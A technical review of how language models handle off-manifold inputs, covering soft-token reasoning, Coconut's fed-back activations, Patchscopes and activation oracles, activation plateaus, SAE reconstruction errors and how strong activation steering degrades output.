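A soft token is the sum Σ pₖeₖ over all V tokens in the vocabulary, where pₖ is the probability of token k and eₖ is its embedding. Suppose a model gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The soft token is (0.6, 0.4), which lies 34° from "so" and 56° from "but", and is shorter than either. When the model is confident, the soft token is nearly an ordinary input. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, it would be only 3° from "so".

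In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) had language models debate in soft tokens, which are weighted averages of token embeddings. Each model answers a question as a sequence of soft tokens, and the others receive these vectors in their prompts before answering again. After the last round, replacing each vector with its nearest token turns the answer back into text. In one case, Llama 2 70B wrote "9" where the right digit was "6", and a soft token would have preserved some of the weight on "6". Pham and colleagues chose weighted averages because models might not handle vectors well outside the convex hull of the token embeddings (the set of all their averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1). They report gains of 0.5% to 5.0% over debates in plain text.

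In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer. At each reasoning step, they kept the 10 or 15 most likely tokens and fed the weighted average of their embeddings back into the model. The answer was still generated as ordinary text. They tested three open models with 32 or 70 billion weights on four mathematics and science benchmarks. Without additional training, average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.5 points and the output was 12% to 22% shorter, using the best settings for each model. The largest gain, from 76.9% to 83.3% on a set of 30 competition problems, amounts to about two problems.

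The justification given for soft tokens is that they approximate an average over many lines of reasoning. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.6 and "but" with probability 0.4, and the model would reach the right answer with probability 0.9 after "so" and 0.2 after "but". Sampling then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A single pass on the soft token gives the same probability only if the output depends linearly on the input, which is not true of a transformer.

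### Do models follow more than the top token?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested soft tokens on three models and eight benchmarks and found that they lowered accuracy. The table gives average accuracy. "Greedy" means always choosing the most likely token, and the last column shows a variant described below.

| Model | Sampled tokens | Greedy tokens | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with random weights |
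|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from a stopping rule. Zhang, He and colleagues end the reasoning early if the model has been very confident for many steps in a row, and the procedure that Wu and colleagues describe has no such rule. When Zhang, He and colleagues tested QwQ-32B without the rule, its score on the 30 competition problems fell from 83.3% to 73.3%, which is lower than with ordinary sampling. The model tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

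Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the repetition to inputs that the model did not receive in training. Wu and colleagues instead attribute it to the model following only the most likely token in the mixture. Soft tokens involve no random sampling, so generation then becomes greedy decoding, which is known to produce repetitive text.

To check this, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B and compared its next prediction after the soft token with its prediction after the top token alone. The two were almost identical at most steps, while the prediction after the second token alone was often completely different. This is weak evidence by itself, because the soft token is almost the same as the top token when the model is confident. For a harder test, they picked steps where the two leading tokens led to different continuations, set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and applied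 the unembedding matrix to the activation after each layer to see which tokens it favoured. Support for both continuations rose in the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's continuation dominated and support for the second's fell.

Similarly, GPT-J's definitions usually switched abruptly halfway between two words. Marro and colleagues found more gradual answers between related words such as "apples" and "bananas", so the abruptness may depend on whether the two tokens can share a continuation.

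The fix proposed by Wu and colleagues is to randomise the weights. They multiply each probability by a random factor and sharpen the result:

wₖ ∝ (pₖ · exp(gₖ))^(1/τ)

where gₖ is a random number from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a constant, here 0.5. If "so" draws 0 and "but" draws 1, the weights are proportional to 0.6² = 0.36 and (0.4 × 2.72)² = 1.18, and "but" gets 77% of the mixture. Soft tokens built this way did 0.4 to 1.1 points better than sampling. The gain is small, but the recovery tells against the view that unfamiliar inputs cause the repetition, since these vectors are mixtures too. The sharpening does move them closer to single tokens, however.

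Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, keep the sampled token in the mixture. Their weights are

wₖ = [H · pₖ + (β + 1 − H) · yₖ] / (β + 1)

where yₖ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, β is a constant, and H is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled to run from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all tokens equally likely). In the "so" and "but" example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, H is only 0.065. If the model samples "so" and β is 1, "but" gets a weight of 1.3%.

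Across four models and four benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Some of the gain is probably due to tuning. On two benchmarks, Zhuang and colleagues reported the best of 72 settings for their method and the best of 12 for ordinary sampling, and the average gain was 2.3 points. On the other two, where they fixed the settings in advance, it was 1.3 points. Plain soft tokens lowered average accuracy for three of the four models and cut QwQ-32B's score on a programming benchmark from 76.3% to 53.4%. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem during training and addresses it with a gate that starts with the sampled token and gradually lets in the mixture.

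Whether soft tokens are off-manifold depends on the sense of the term, and the two main papers disagree. Wu and colleagues say soft tokens stay within the model's input space because they lie in the convex hull of the token embeddings, while Zhang, He and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. Lying in the hull does not ensure that a model can use an input well. An equal-weight average of the five likeliest tokens is also in the hull, but QwQ-32B solved only 6.7% of the competition problems with that input. Such an average gives a digit the model considers very unlikely the same weight as the one it is sure of. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains models on soft tokens with reinforcement learning, also warns that a model cannot use every point in the hull equally well.

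Text cannot produce a soft token. For a model without special training, soft tokens are close to typical input when the model is confident about the next token and further away when it is uncertain. Training on soft tokens makes them part of the model's ordinary input, but text still cannot produce them.

### Why an untrained model cannot use its own final activation

A soft token contains only the information in the model's probabilities. The final activation, from which the model computes those probabilities, could contain more. Hidden-state feedback uses this activation directly as the next input ("hidden state" is the usual name for an activation in this literature).

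The problem is that the final activation and the input embedding serve different purposes. After "Paris is the capital of", the final activation has to give a high score to "France", while the first layer needs a vector that identifies the token at the current position. Zhang, He and colleagues note that models with fewer than 7 billion weights typically use one table for both input embeddings and output scores, so a final activation that points towards the output vector for "France" also points towards its input embedding. Larger models usually have two separate tables, and nothing in their training makes them match.

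*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) compared the two sets of vectors and found that they form separate clouds with different means and variances. *Fill the GAP* (2026) measured vector lengths in Monet-7B, a model that reasons about images and feeds back its final activation after normalisation. That activation was about 290 times as long as the input embeddings at text positions and 4.7 times as long as those at image positions. When the residual stream starts 290 times too long, the layers' additions hardly change its direction, as happened with the very long vectors in GPT-J.

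When Zhang, He and colleagues fed QwQ-32B its own final activations without any additional training, it solved none of the competition problems or programming tasks and always ran to the 32,768-token limit. Zhuang and colleagues tried the same thing and found that their models could not interpret the vectors. These are the clearest cases so far of off-manifold input producing useless output.

A simple correction goes some way without training. Let U be the table of output vectors and E the table of input embeddings, with one row per token. Then choose the matrix A that brings UA as close to E as possible:

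A = U⁺E

where U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. Multiplying a token's output vector by A gives approximately that token's input embedding, and multiplying a final activation by A gives a vector of roughly the kind the first layer expects. *LaTER* (2026) reports that strong reasoning models can take several latent steps (steps without writing a token) this way before they return to text. The match is approximate. *SkillMem* (2026), which uses the same correction, keeps a separate term in its analysis for the mismatch that remains.

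### How Coconut trains a model to read its own activations

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained a model to use activations fed back to it as input. Their method, Coconut, starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors, one step at a time.

Suppose a problem's written solution is "3 × 4 = 12", "12 − 5 = 7" and "7 × 2 = 14". The model first trains on all three lines. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first line. The model reads the question and a marker that opens latent mode, and then its final activation becomes the next input, twice. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model has to write the remaining two lines. Later stages replace the second line and then the third, until there are only vectors between the question and the answer.

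The training loss covers only the text after the vectors. Gradients flow back through the vectors into the weights, so training can change both how the last layer produces a vector and how the first layers process it. The first vectors only have to help predict the text that follows, and need not encode a specific step such as "3 × 4 = 12". Training starts with most of the reasoning still in words, so the model has to learn to use just one or two unfamiliar inputs at a time.

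Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 using GSM8k, a set of school math problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through a network of invented categories.

| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| To write out its reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| To answer directly | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
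| The same stages with nothing in place of the vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| The same stages with a fixed "pause" token in place of the vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Without the staged training, the model did no better than one that answers directly. In the last row, the replacement is always the same learned token, which gives the model extra computation but carries no information from the previous step. Feeding back vectors scored 10 points higher than this on GSM8k but only 0.4 higher on ProsQA, so nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA comes from the staged training.

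Hao and colleagues' best-known claim is that a vector can hold several lines of reasoning at once. They ended latent mode early on ProsQA puzzles and examined which category the model would name next. In one puzzle, the model favoured "lempus" after one vector, with probability 0.33, but after two vectors it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They interpret this as a search that explores several branches before it settles. The probabilities may well reflect such a search, but GPT-2 solves the puzzles almost as well with pause tokens in place of the vectors, so it does not need the vectors to carry out the search.

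### Whether the vectors carry reasoning

Later researchers changed or replaced the vectors in trained models and measured the damage. Most found less damage than expected if the vectors held the intermediate results. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) perturbed Coconut's vectors and the written reasoning of ordinary models. The written reasoning was sensitive to these changes, but Coconut's vectors hardly were. They also found that Coconut models rely on shortcuts in the training data, and they call the method pseudo-reasoning.

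*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut with between 6 and 21 vectors. Accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%, so the number of vectors made little difference. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four designs for models that reason about images, including Monet. In each design, accuracy stayed roughly the same when the vectors were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative substitute.

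A poorly scaled vector can still do harm even if it carries little information. *Fill the GAP* found that simply rescaling Monet's vectors when the model runs improves its performance. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) separated length from content more directly, in a model trained to switch in and out of latent steps:

- replacing the vector with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%;
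- skipping the latent step altogether cut it to 81.0%;
- replacing the vector with a random one of the same length cut it only to 90.5%.

A random vector of the right length was therefore better than no step, and far better than a vector of length zero. The direction accounts for 9.5 points, so the vector held something useful, but the model depended more on receiving an input of the expected length.

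There is also evidence that continuous steps can improve accuracy. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained models to answer questions about random trees. Coconut reached 97.6% with a fixed schedule and 99.9% when it moved to the next training stage only after mastering the previous one, while a control trained in stages without continuous steps reached 49.0%. This version of Coconut also had to predict an intermediate point in the tree, which gives its vectors something definite to encode. The paper's own method reached 99.9% without that extra target. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) found that giving each of Coconut's vectors a target to predict raised accuracy from the fourth stage on.

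The findings are consistent with each other if a model stores intermediate results in the vectors only when it has to. When extra computation or a shortcut is enough, as on ProsQA, training does not push the model to store anything specific in them.

Errors can also build up over long chains of vectors. In text, sampling corrects small errors in the final activation because the next input is always an exact token embedding. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) points out that latent mode has no such step. In the first training phase, the model receives the correct input at every latent position, but in use it receives its own predictions, which are slightly off. Each error shifts the next activation and therefore the next input, and over tens to hundreds of steps the reasoning loses coherence. To counter this, a second phase trains the model on its own predictions.

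Before training, a fed-back activation is off-manifold in every sense that applies at the input. It is not a token embedding, no text produces it at the input, its length and direction are far from those of typical inputs, and the later layers cannot use it. Training teaches the later layers to use the activation but does not necessarily move it closer to typical inputs. *Fill the GAP* found that Monet's fed-back activations were 290 times too long even after Monet had learned from them. These activations are typical of the model's new training data but remain as atypical of text as before.

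### Asking a model to describe an activation

Hidden-state feedback returns an activation to the text it came from, but interpretability researchers also insert activations into other texts to have the model translate them into words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) sets out the general method. The researcher records the activation at one position and layer while the model reads a source text. The model then runs on a separate prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and the researcher replaces the activation at X with the recorded one, either unchanged or after a fitted linear map. The later layers continue from the replaced activation, and the model writes an answer.

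Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow how a model builds up the meaning of a name. The activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" produced descriptions of Great Britain at an early layer, then of the Great Depression at a later one, and finally of Alexander. The method needs no training data, but on twelve tasks of reading a fact from an activation, it beat trained classifiers on six and did about as well on five. *SelfIE* (2024) uses the same basic idea to have a model explain its own activations in sentences.

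In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about activations. This oracle is a copy of a chat model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt specifies the layer that the activations come from and contains placeholder tokens for the activations, followed by a question. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the training set has about a million examples, including questions about system prompts and the prediction of nearby text. In one test, the researchers had trained another model to make a user guess the word "tree" without writing it, and the oracle named the word from that model's activations.

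The oracle's own activation r at a placeholder stays in place, and the recorded activation v joins it after rescaling:

r ← r + s · ‖r‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction v/‖v‖ keeps the direction of v and gives it length 1, and multiplying by ‖r‖ gives it the normal length for that point in the oracle. The strength s is 1 by default. Rescaling is necessary because activations grow with depth, and Karvonen and colleagues insert the vector after the oracle's second layer, where activations are still short.

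Suppose r has length 10 and v, from a middle layer, has length 100, and the two are perpendicular. With rescaling and s = 1, the result has length 14 and is at 45° to each. Without rescaling, it has length 100 and is 84° from r, so the prompt's contribution nearly disappears, and later layers, whose outputs are scaled for a stream of length 10, can barely process it. With rescaling and s = 0.1, the insertion is too weak. It turns r by only 6°, so the oracle has little information beyond the question.

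The main hazard of the method is that the model will still write a fluent answer in both cases. GPT-J's definitions of vectors that were too long were also grammatical, and nothing in them showed that the scale was wrong.

Matching the local norm is a sensible default, but it may not be the best choice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends inserting activations at a larger scale, along with using better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions. Because the paper proposes these changes together, its recommendation does not show how much the scale matters on its own. An oracle's ability to read activations also depends on the scale used in training, so changing s afterwards gives it unfamiliar inputs.

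The recorded activation is an unusual case for the four senses of off-manifold because a real text produced it, so it is ordinary in its original layer and context. Moving it to a different layer and context makes it atypical, and rescaling corrects only the change in length. Patchscopes relies on the later layers handling this without any training, which they often do when the inserted vector represents a word or a name. An oracle is trained on a million examples, which makes such insertions typical for it, at least when the activations resemble those in its training set. Activations from a model that behaves very differently are still atypical.

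Answers can be misread even when the insertion works. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the insertion can add information, so an answer shows what the model can derive from the activation, some of which may not have been stored there. An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies this as a problem for evaluation, because such an oracle can score as well as one that reads the model's internal state.

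## How models absorb or amplify changes to their activations

Steering adds a vector to an activation, and the model's output may change a lot or hardly at all depending on that vector's length and direction. To measure the effect, researchers move an ordinary activation a set distance in a chosen direction, run the remaining layers and compare the new next-token probabilities with the original ones.

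Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They ran it on 10-token texts and changed the activation at the last position, just before the second layer. In some runs they added a longer and longer vector. In others they rotated the activation, which keeps its length the same:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

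Here a is the original activation, u is a unit vector perpendicular to a, and θ is the angle between a and the new activation. Rotating the activation by θ moves it a distance of 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so a 40° rotation moves it 0.68 times its length.

They measured the change in output mainly with the KL divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), where pₖ is the original probability of token k and qₖ is the new one. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. This is close to 0.5, the level Heimersheim and Mendel used to mark a clear change in output.

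Rotating real activations in random directions by up to about 40° barely changed GPT-2's output. When the rotation started from artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real ones, the output began to change immediately. GPT-2 therefore absorbs random changes around activations that text produces, but not around every vector with similar statistics.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, changing the direction of activations damaged next-token prediction up to 42.9 times as much as changing their length. This fits the role of normalisation, which passes only the direction to the next block. But changing their length did more damage on a test of subject-verb agreement, and models with other architectures behaved differently.

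### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations towards each other instead of in random directions. They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, recorded the last-position activations A and B after the first layer, and put points on the line between them back into the first prompt. The change in output at a fraction α of the way is

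d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F gives the final activation, just before the model computes its next-token scores.

For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the curve for Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then stayed nearly flat again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat zones stable regions, and other papers call them activation plateaus. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that both activations lie in one region. A straight line alone is weak evidence of that, because untrained models, which have no stable regions, also give nearly straight lines. The curve also doesn't show whether the total change between the two prompts was small, because they divide each curve by that total.

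Larger samples give better evidence. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books, the jump was sharper in larger models, both among OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion weights and among Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion. It also sharpened during training. Coloured maps of the plane through three activations show a smooth gradient before training and solid patches with narrow borders later.

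The regions of activation space where a model's output barely changes are much larger than the pieces that its neurons cut the space into. Moving an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on a dissimilar prompt usually crosses one region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switch sign. Most of those switches therefore make little difference to the output.

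Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when activations were rotated, so the earlier Gemma result may depend on the model version or the method.

### Sentences with a radius

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find a single vector of 768 numbers that made a small GPT-2 model write a chosen sentence. They added the vector to the activations in the middle of the model and gave the model only a start token as input. This worked almost perfectly for sentences of up to 128 tokens, even when they added the vector only at the first step. The same search at the input embeddings mostly failed.

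A vector that makes the model write a particular sentence can be moved some distance in any direction without changing the sentence. Along the line between the vectors for two restaurant reviews, the model wrote the first review, "all was hot and good.", for the first 30% of the way and the second, about a turkey sandwich, from 80% of the way to the end. In between, it wrote grammatical mixtures of the two. In another test, eight searches from different random starting points found eight different vectors for each sentence, and their average still produced the sentence nearly perfectly.

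Part of this stability comes from greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. The text stays the same until a different token becomes the most likely, even if the probabilities have shifted considerably. A radius within which the text doesn't change is therefore weaker evidence of stability than a flat KL curve.

The vectors that encode sentences also do not follow a simple distribution. Subramani and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each coordinate of 4,000 of these vectors, then sampled 24 new vectors. Only five produced full sentences, and the other 19 produced single tokens or phrases.

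### How the layers produce a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that produces the plateaus. They recorded every layer after the change and found that each one flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the boundary. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most.

They then fixed the attention outputs at their average over the whole line between two prompts, and the curves changed little. When they fixed the feed-forward outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared. Along the line, the feed-forward blocks are most sensitive to their input at the boundary, where many neurons switch on or off.

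A small effect in each layer is enough to produce a sharp jump at the end. Let x be the position on the line between two prompts' activations, from 0 at one prompt to 1 at the other, and suppose that each layer maps x to 3x² − 2x³. This function is flat at both ends and has a slope of 1.5 in the middle. A point at 0.30 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three, while a point at 0.70 moves to 0.96 after three. The slopes at the midpoint multiply across layers, giving 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, after ten layers. Real layers are less regular, but Shinkle and Heimersheim describe the same kind of accumulation.

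Normalisation is not necessary for the effect. A version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation layers gave almost the same curves, though this evidence is not fully independent because developers made that version by fine-tuning a model that had the layers. In the ordinary model, normalisation may help sharpen the boundary, because the activations become shorter near it and each added vector changes their direction more.

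### Error correction or saturation

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their experiment to test a theory about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so if 100 features are active at strength 1, an inactive feature reads about √100/64 = 0.16 instead of 0. If later layers computed with this noise, it could grow from layer to layer. The theory predicts that networks must suppress it, for example with neurons that don't respond to readings below 0.5.

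Such a network would absorb most random changes. A random vector of length 5 adds about 5/64 = 0.08 to a typical reading, far below the threshold, whereas a vector of length 5 along one feature adds 5 to that feature's reading. The plateau should therefore be wide in random directions and narrow along features.

Saturation is a simpler explanation for layers' weak response to small changes than a mechanism that removes noise. A neuron whose input is far below zero outputs almost nothing, and a small change to that input leaves the output near zero. Normalisation also limits the effect of any change that mostly affects an activation's length. On this reading, the weak response comes from the shape of the layers' functions. Saturation in the final softmax is probably not the cause, because late-layer activations, which come before it, also have plateaus.

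A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post gave a more general reason to expect plateaus in any model that works well. An exam question produces slightly different activations when it follows different worked examples, but the right answer is the same, so a good model has to ignore the difference. Training does not push the model to be consistent far from real activations. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be stable but not the mechanism that makes it stable. He agreed that the results do not show whether a model uses superposition.

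If the layers actively correct errors, they should write something that cancels the added vector, whereas if they merely saturate, the vector stays in the residual stream and its share shrinks as the layers add their usual outputs. Both mechanisms would leave the final activation nearly unchanged in relative terms, and both would fail once the feed-forward outputs are frozen, so Shinkle and Heimersheim's results are consistent with either. Tracking the added vector from layer to layer would be a more direct test.

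The error-correction theory also predicts that a network responds more to changes along features than to changes along arbitrary mixtures of them. Saturation of normalisation alone would not produce this difference. Saturation of individual neurons could, if their thresholds line up with features, and the two explanations would then differ mainly in whether the saturation serves to correct errors.

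### Why the line between two activations should leave the distribution

If activations are sums of a few active features, most of the space between them should be unfamiliar to the model. For example, if each activation uses about 100 of 20,000 features, the midpoint between two unrelated activations contains about 200 features at half strength, a combination that text does not normally produce. Moving along a single feature changes only that feature, so the result may still look ordinary. Interpolation and steering should therefore quickly produce activations unlike those from text, unless their direction is a feature or a combination of already active features.

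Error correction complicates this argument. A tenth of the way along the line, the new features are present at only a tenth of their strength, so a model that ignores weak features would still process the activation as the original one. The limit of 100 features is also approximate, so the distribution has no sharp boundary. Even so, the argument makes stable regions harder to explain, because it implies that the interpolation experiments take place well outside the distribution, where the model's outputs nonetheless stay steady for much of the line.

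### Directions compared at equal length

Comparisons with random directions depend heavily on how those directions are chosen. Heimersheim and Mendel found that directions drawn evenly from the whole space have much less effect than random directions that follow the covariance of real activations. Evenly drawn directions mostly move the activation where real activations hardly vary, and almost any other direction can seem to have an unusually large effect in comparison.

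Against the covariance-matched directions, moving towards another real activation still changed the output sooner. But this comparison had a flaw too. The direction from the base activation x to another activation y is y − x, so moving along it also removes some of x. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, a forum version of a paper by Lee and Heimersheim, reports that directions containing −x change the output more on average than those that do not. It proposes instead the difference between two activations that are both unrelated to the base text. Under the linear representation hypothesis this is

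x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction, so the part common to all activations cancels. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 post saying that the flaw may explain much of the original difference. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) still found GPT-2 more sensitive towards real activations than in random directions.

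Directions computed as a difference of means have a larger effect. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) computed them from 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as the same sentence in English and Mandarin, and rotated activations along them at an early layer of Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. The activations left the plateau at much smaller angles than when they were rotated along differences between random texts. When Qwen 3's activations were rotated from English toward Mandarin, the share of Mandarin in the output peaked at about 80%, at an angle of about 20°. The response of the later layers peaked at about the same angle.

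SAE feature directions mostly behaved like random ones in the same experiment. It made little difference whether the features were active on the text, active on the opposite kind of text or picked at random from the SAE. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the effect depends on the SAE. Features from SAEs that use fewer features at once had more influence, but features from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output had no more influence than those from ordinary SAEs.

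### The dispute over SAE errors

An SAE's reconstruction error defines a direction, from an activation to the SAE's imperfect copy of it. In a 2024 experiment cited by Heimersheim and Mendel, Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's copy or a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the SAE's copy changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model uses.

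The random points in that comparison came from directions drawn evenly from the whole space, to which GPT-2 is unusually insensitive. When Lee (2024) compared the SAE errors with the improved baseline instead, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful. They still change the output, but about as much as one would expect from a vector of that length that resembles differences between real activations.

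The errors are also partly predictable. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same texts as smaller ones. The part of the error that no linear function predicts may be of a different kind, and may include error that the SAE introduces.

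*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* combined SAE features to copy the statistics and geometry of real activations. Moving an activation towards these artificial ones affected the model much as moving it towards real ones did, but the artificial activations had no plateaus around them. Either the SAE features leave out something that the plateaus depend on, or real activations combine features in ways that the artificial ones did not capture.

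### A test with mixtures of directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the claim that models respond more to features than to mixtures of them. They rotated an activation towards one direction, then another, then mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response of the second-to-last layer passed a threshold. They modelled the response to a change v as a function of

Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ

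where fᵢ are the candidate feature directions, wᵢ their weights and p an exponent to estimate. With p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as either one alone. With a larger p, the mixture has to go further, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

With an exponent of 2, the sum is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions. It therefore cannot favour every feature if the model has more features than dimensions. The table gives the estimates for Gemma-2-9B. The MELBO method searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers.

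| Directions | Average exponent p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

For difference-of-means directions, the exponent stayed above 2 for every layer and measure of response in all six models tested, which had 1.7 to 9 billion weights. It fell steadily to 2 as these directions were rotated towards random ones. This is the best evidence so far that models treat some directions differently from mixtures of them.

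The effect is small, however. At the median exponent of 2.30 for difference-of-means directions, a change that mixes two directions evenly has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect, compared with 41% if each feature had its own separate threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect true features to have higher exponents, because the directions they tested only approximate those features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

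The exponent for SAE features is consistent with the finding that they act like random directions. The exponent compares a mixture with its components, after dividing out how sensitive the model is to each, so SAE directions can need as large a rotation as random ones and still have an exponent above 2.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow for explanations other than feature-specific error correction. Plateaus may come from a general robustness that the model learned in training, or the layers may map small off-manifold changes back to the manifold without using fixed feature directions. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions that maximise p and found some with high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

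## Why strong activation steering degrades output

A model absorbs many small changes to its activations, so steering works only if the added vector is long enough to overcome this. There is often little room between that point and the point where the output gets worse. The usual method adds the same vector at one layer for every token the model writes:

h̃ = h + m · v

Steering adds mv to the activation h that the text produces, where v is the steering vector and the multiplier m sets the steering strength. If v is an unscaled difference of means, m = 1 moves the average activation of the prompts that lack the trait onto the average of those that show it. Larger values move it past that average.

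### From no effect to nonsense

As the steering strength m grows, the output typically changes in the same order. At first it stays almost the same. Then the wanted trait appears in text that still answers the question. After that, the model drifts off the question, repeats itself and finally writes nonsense. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last stage with a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##".

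*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as a pirate, punctuation habits and impersonations of famous scientists. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15, at strengths m between 1 and 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The trait score rose to a peak at low or moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. Only a few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

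Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. If these averages include the highest steering strengths, they overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength.

The results also depended on the behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on trait expression and prompting 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a disposition the model already has but cannot supply biographical facts about a public figure such as Marie Curie.

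*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the final score zero. For each concept, the benchmark used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to score that strength. Prompting averaged 0.894, difference-of-means vectors 0.239 and SAE directions 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of SAEs.

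With every method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as steering strength increased. Wu and colleagues note that this agrees with an evaluation of feature steering by Durmus and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later layers.

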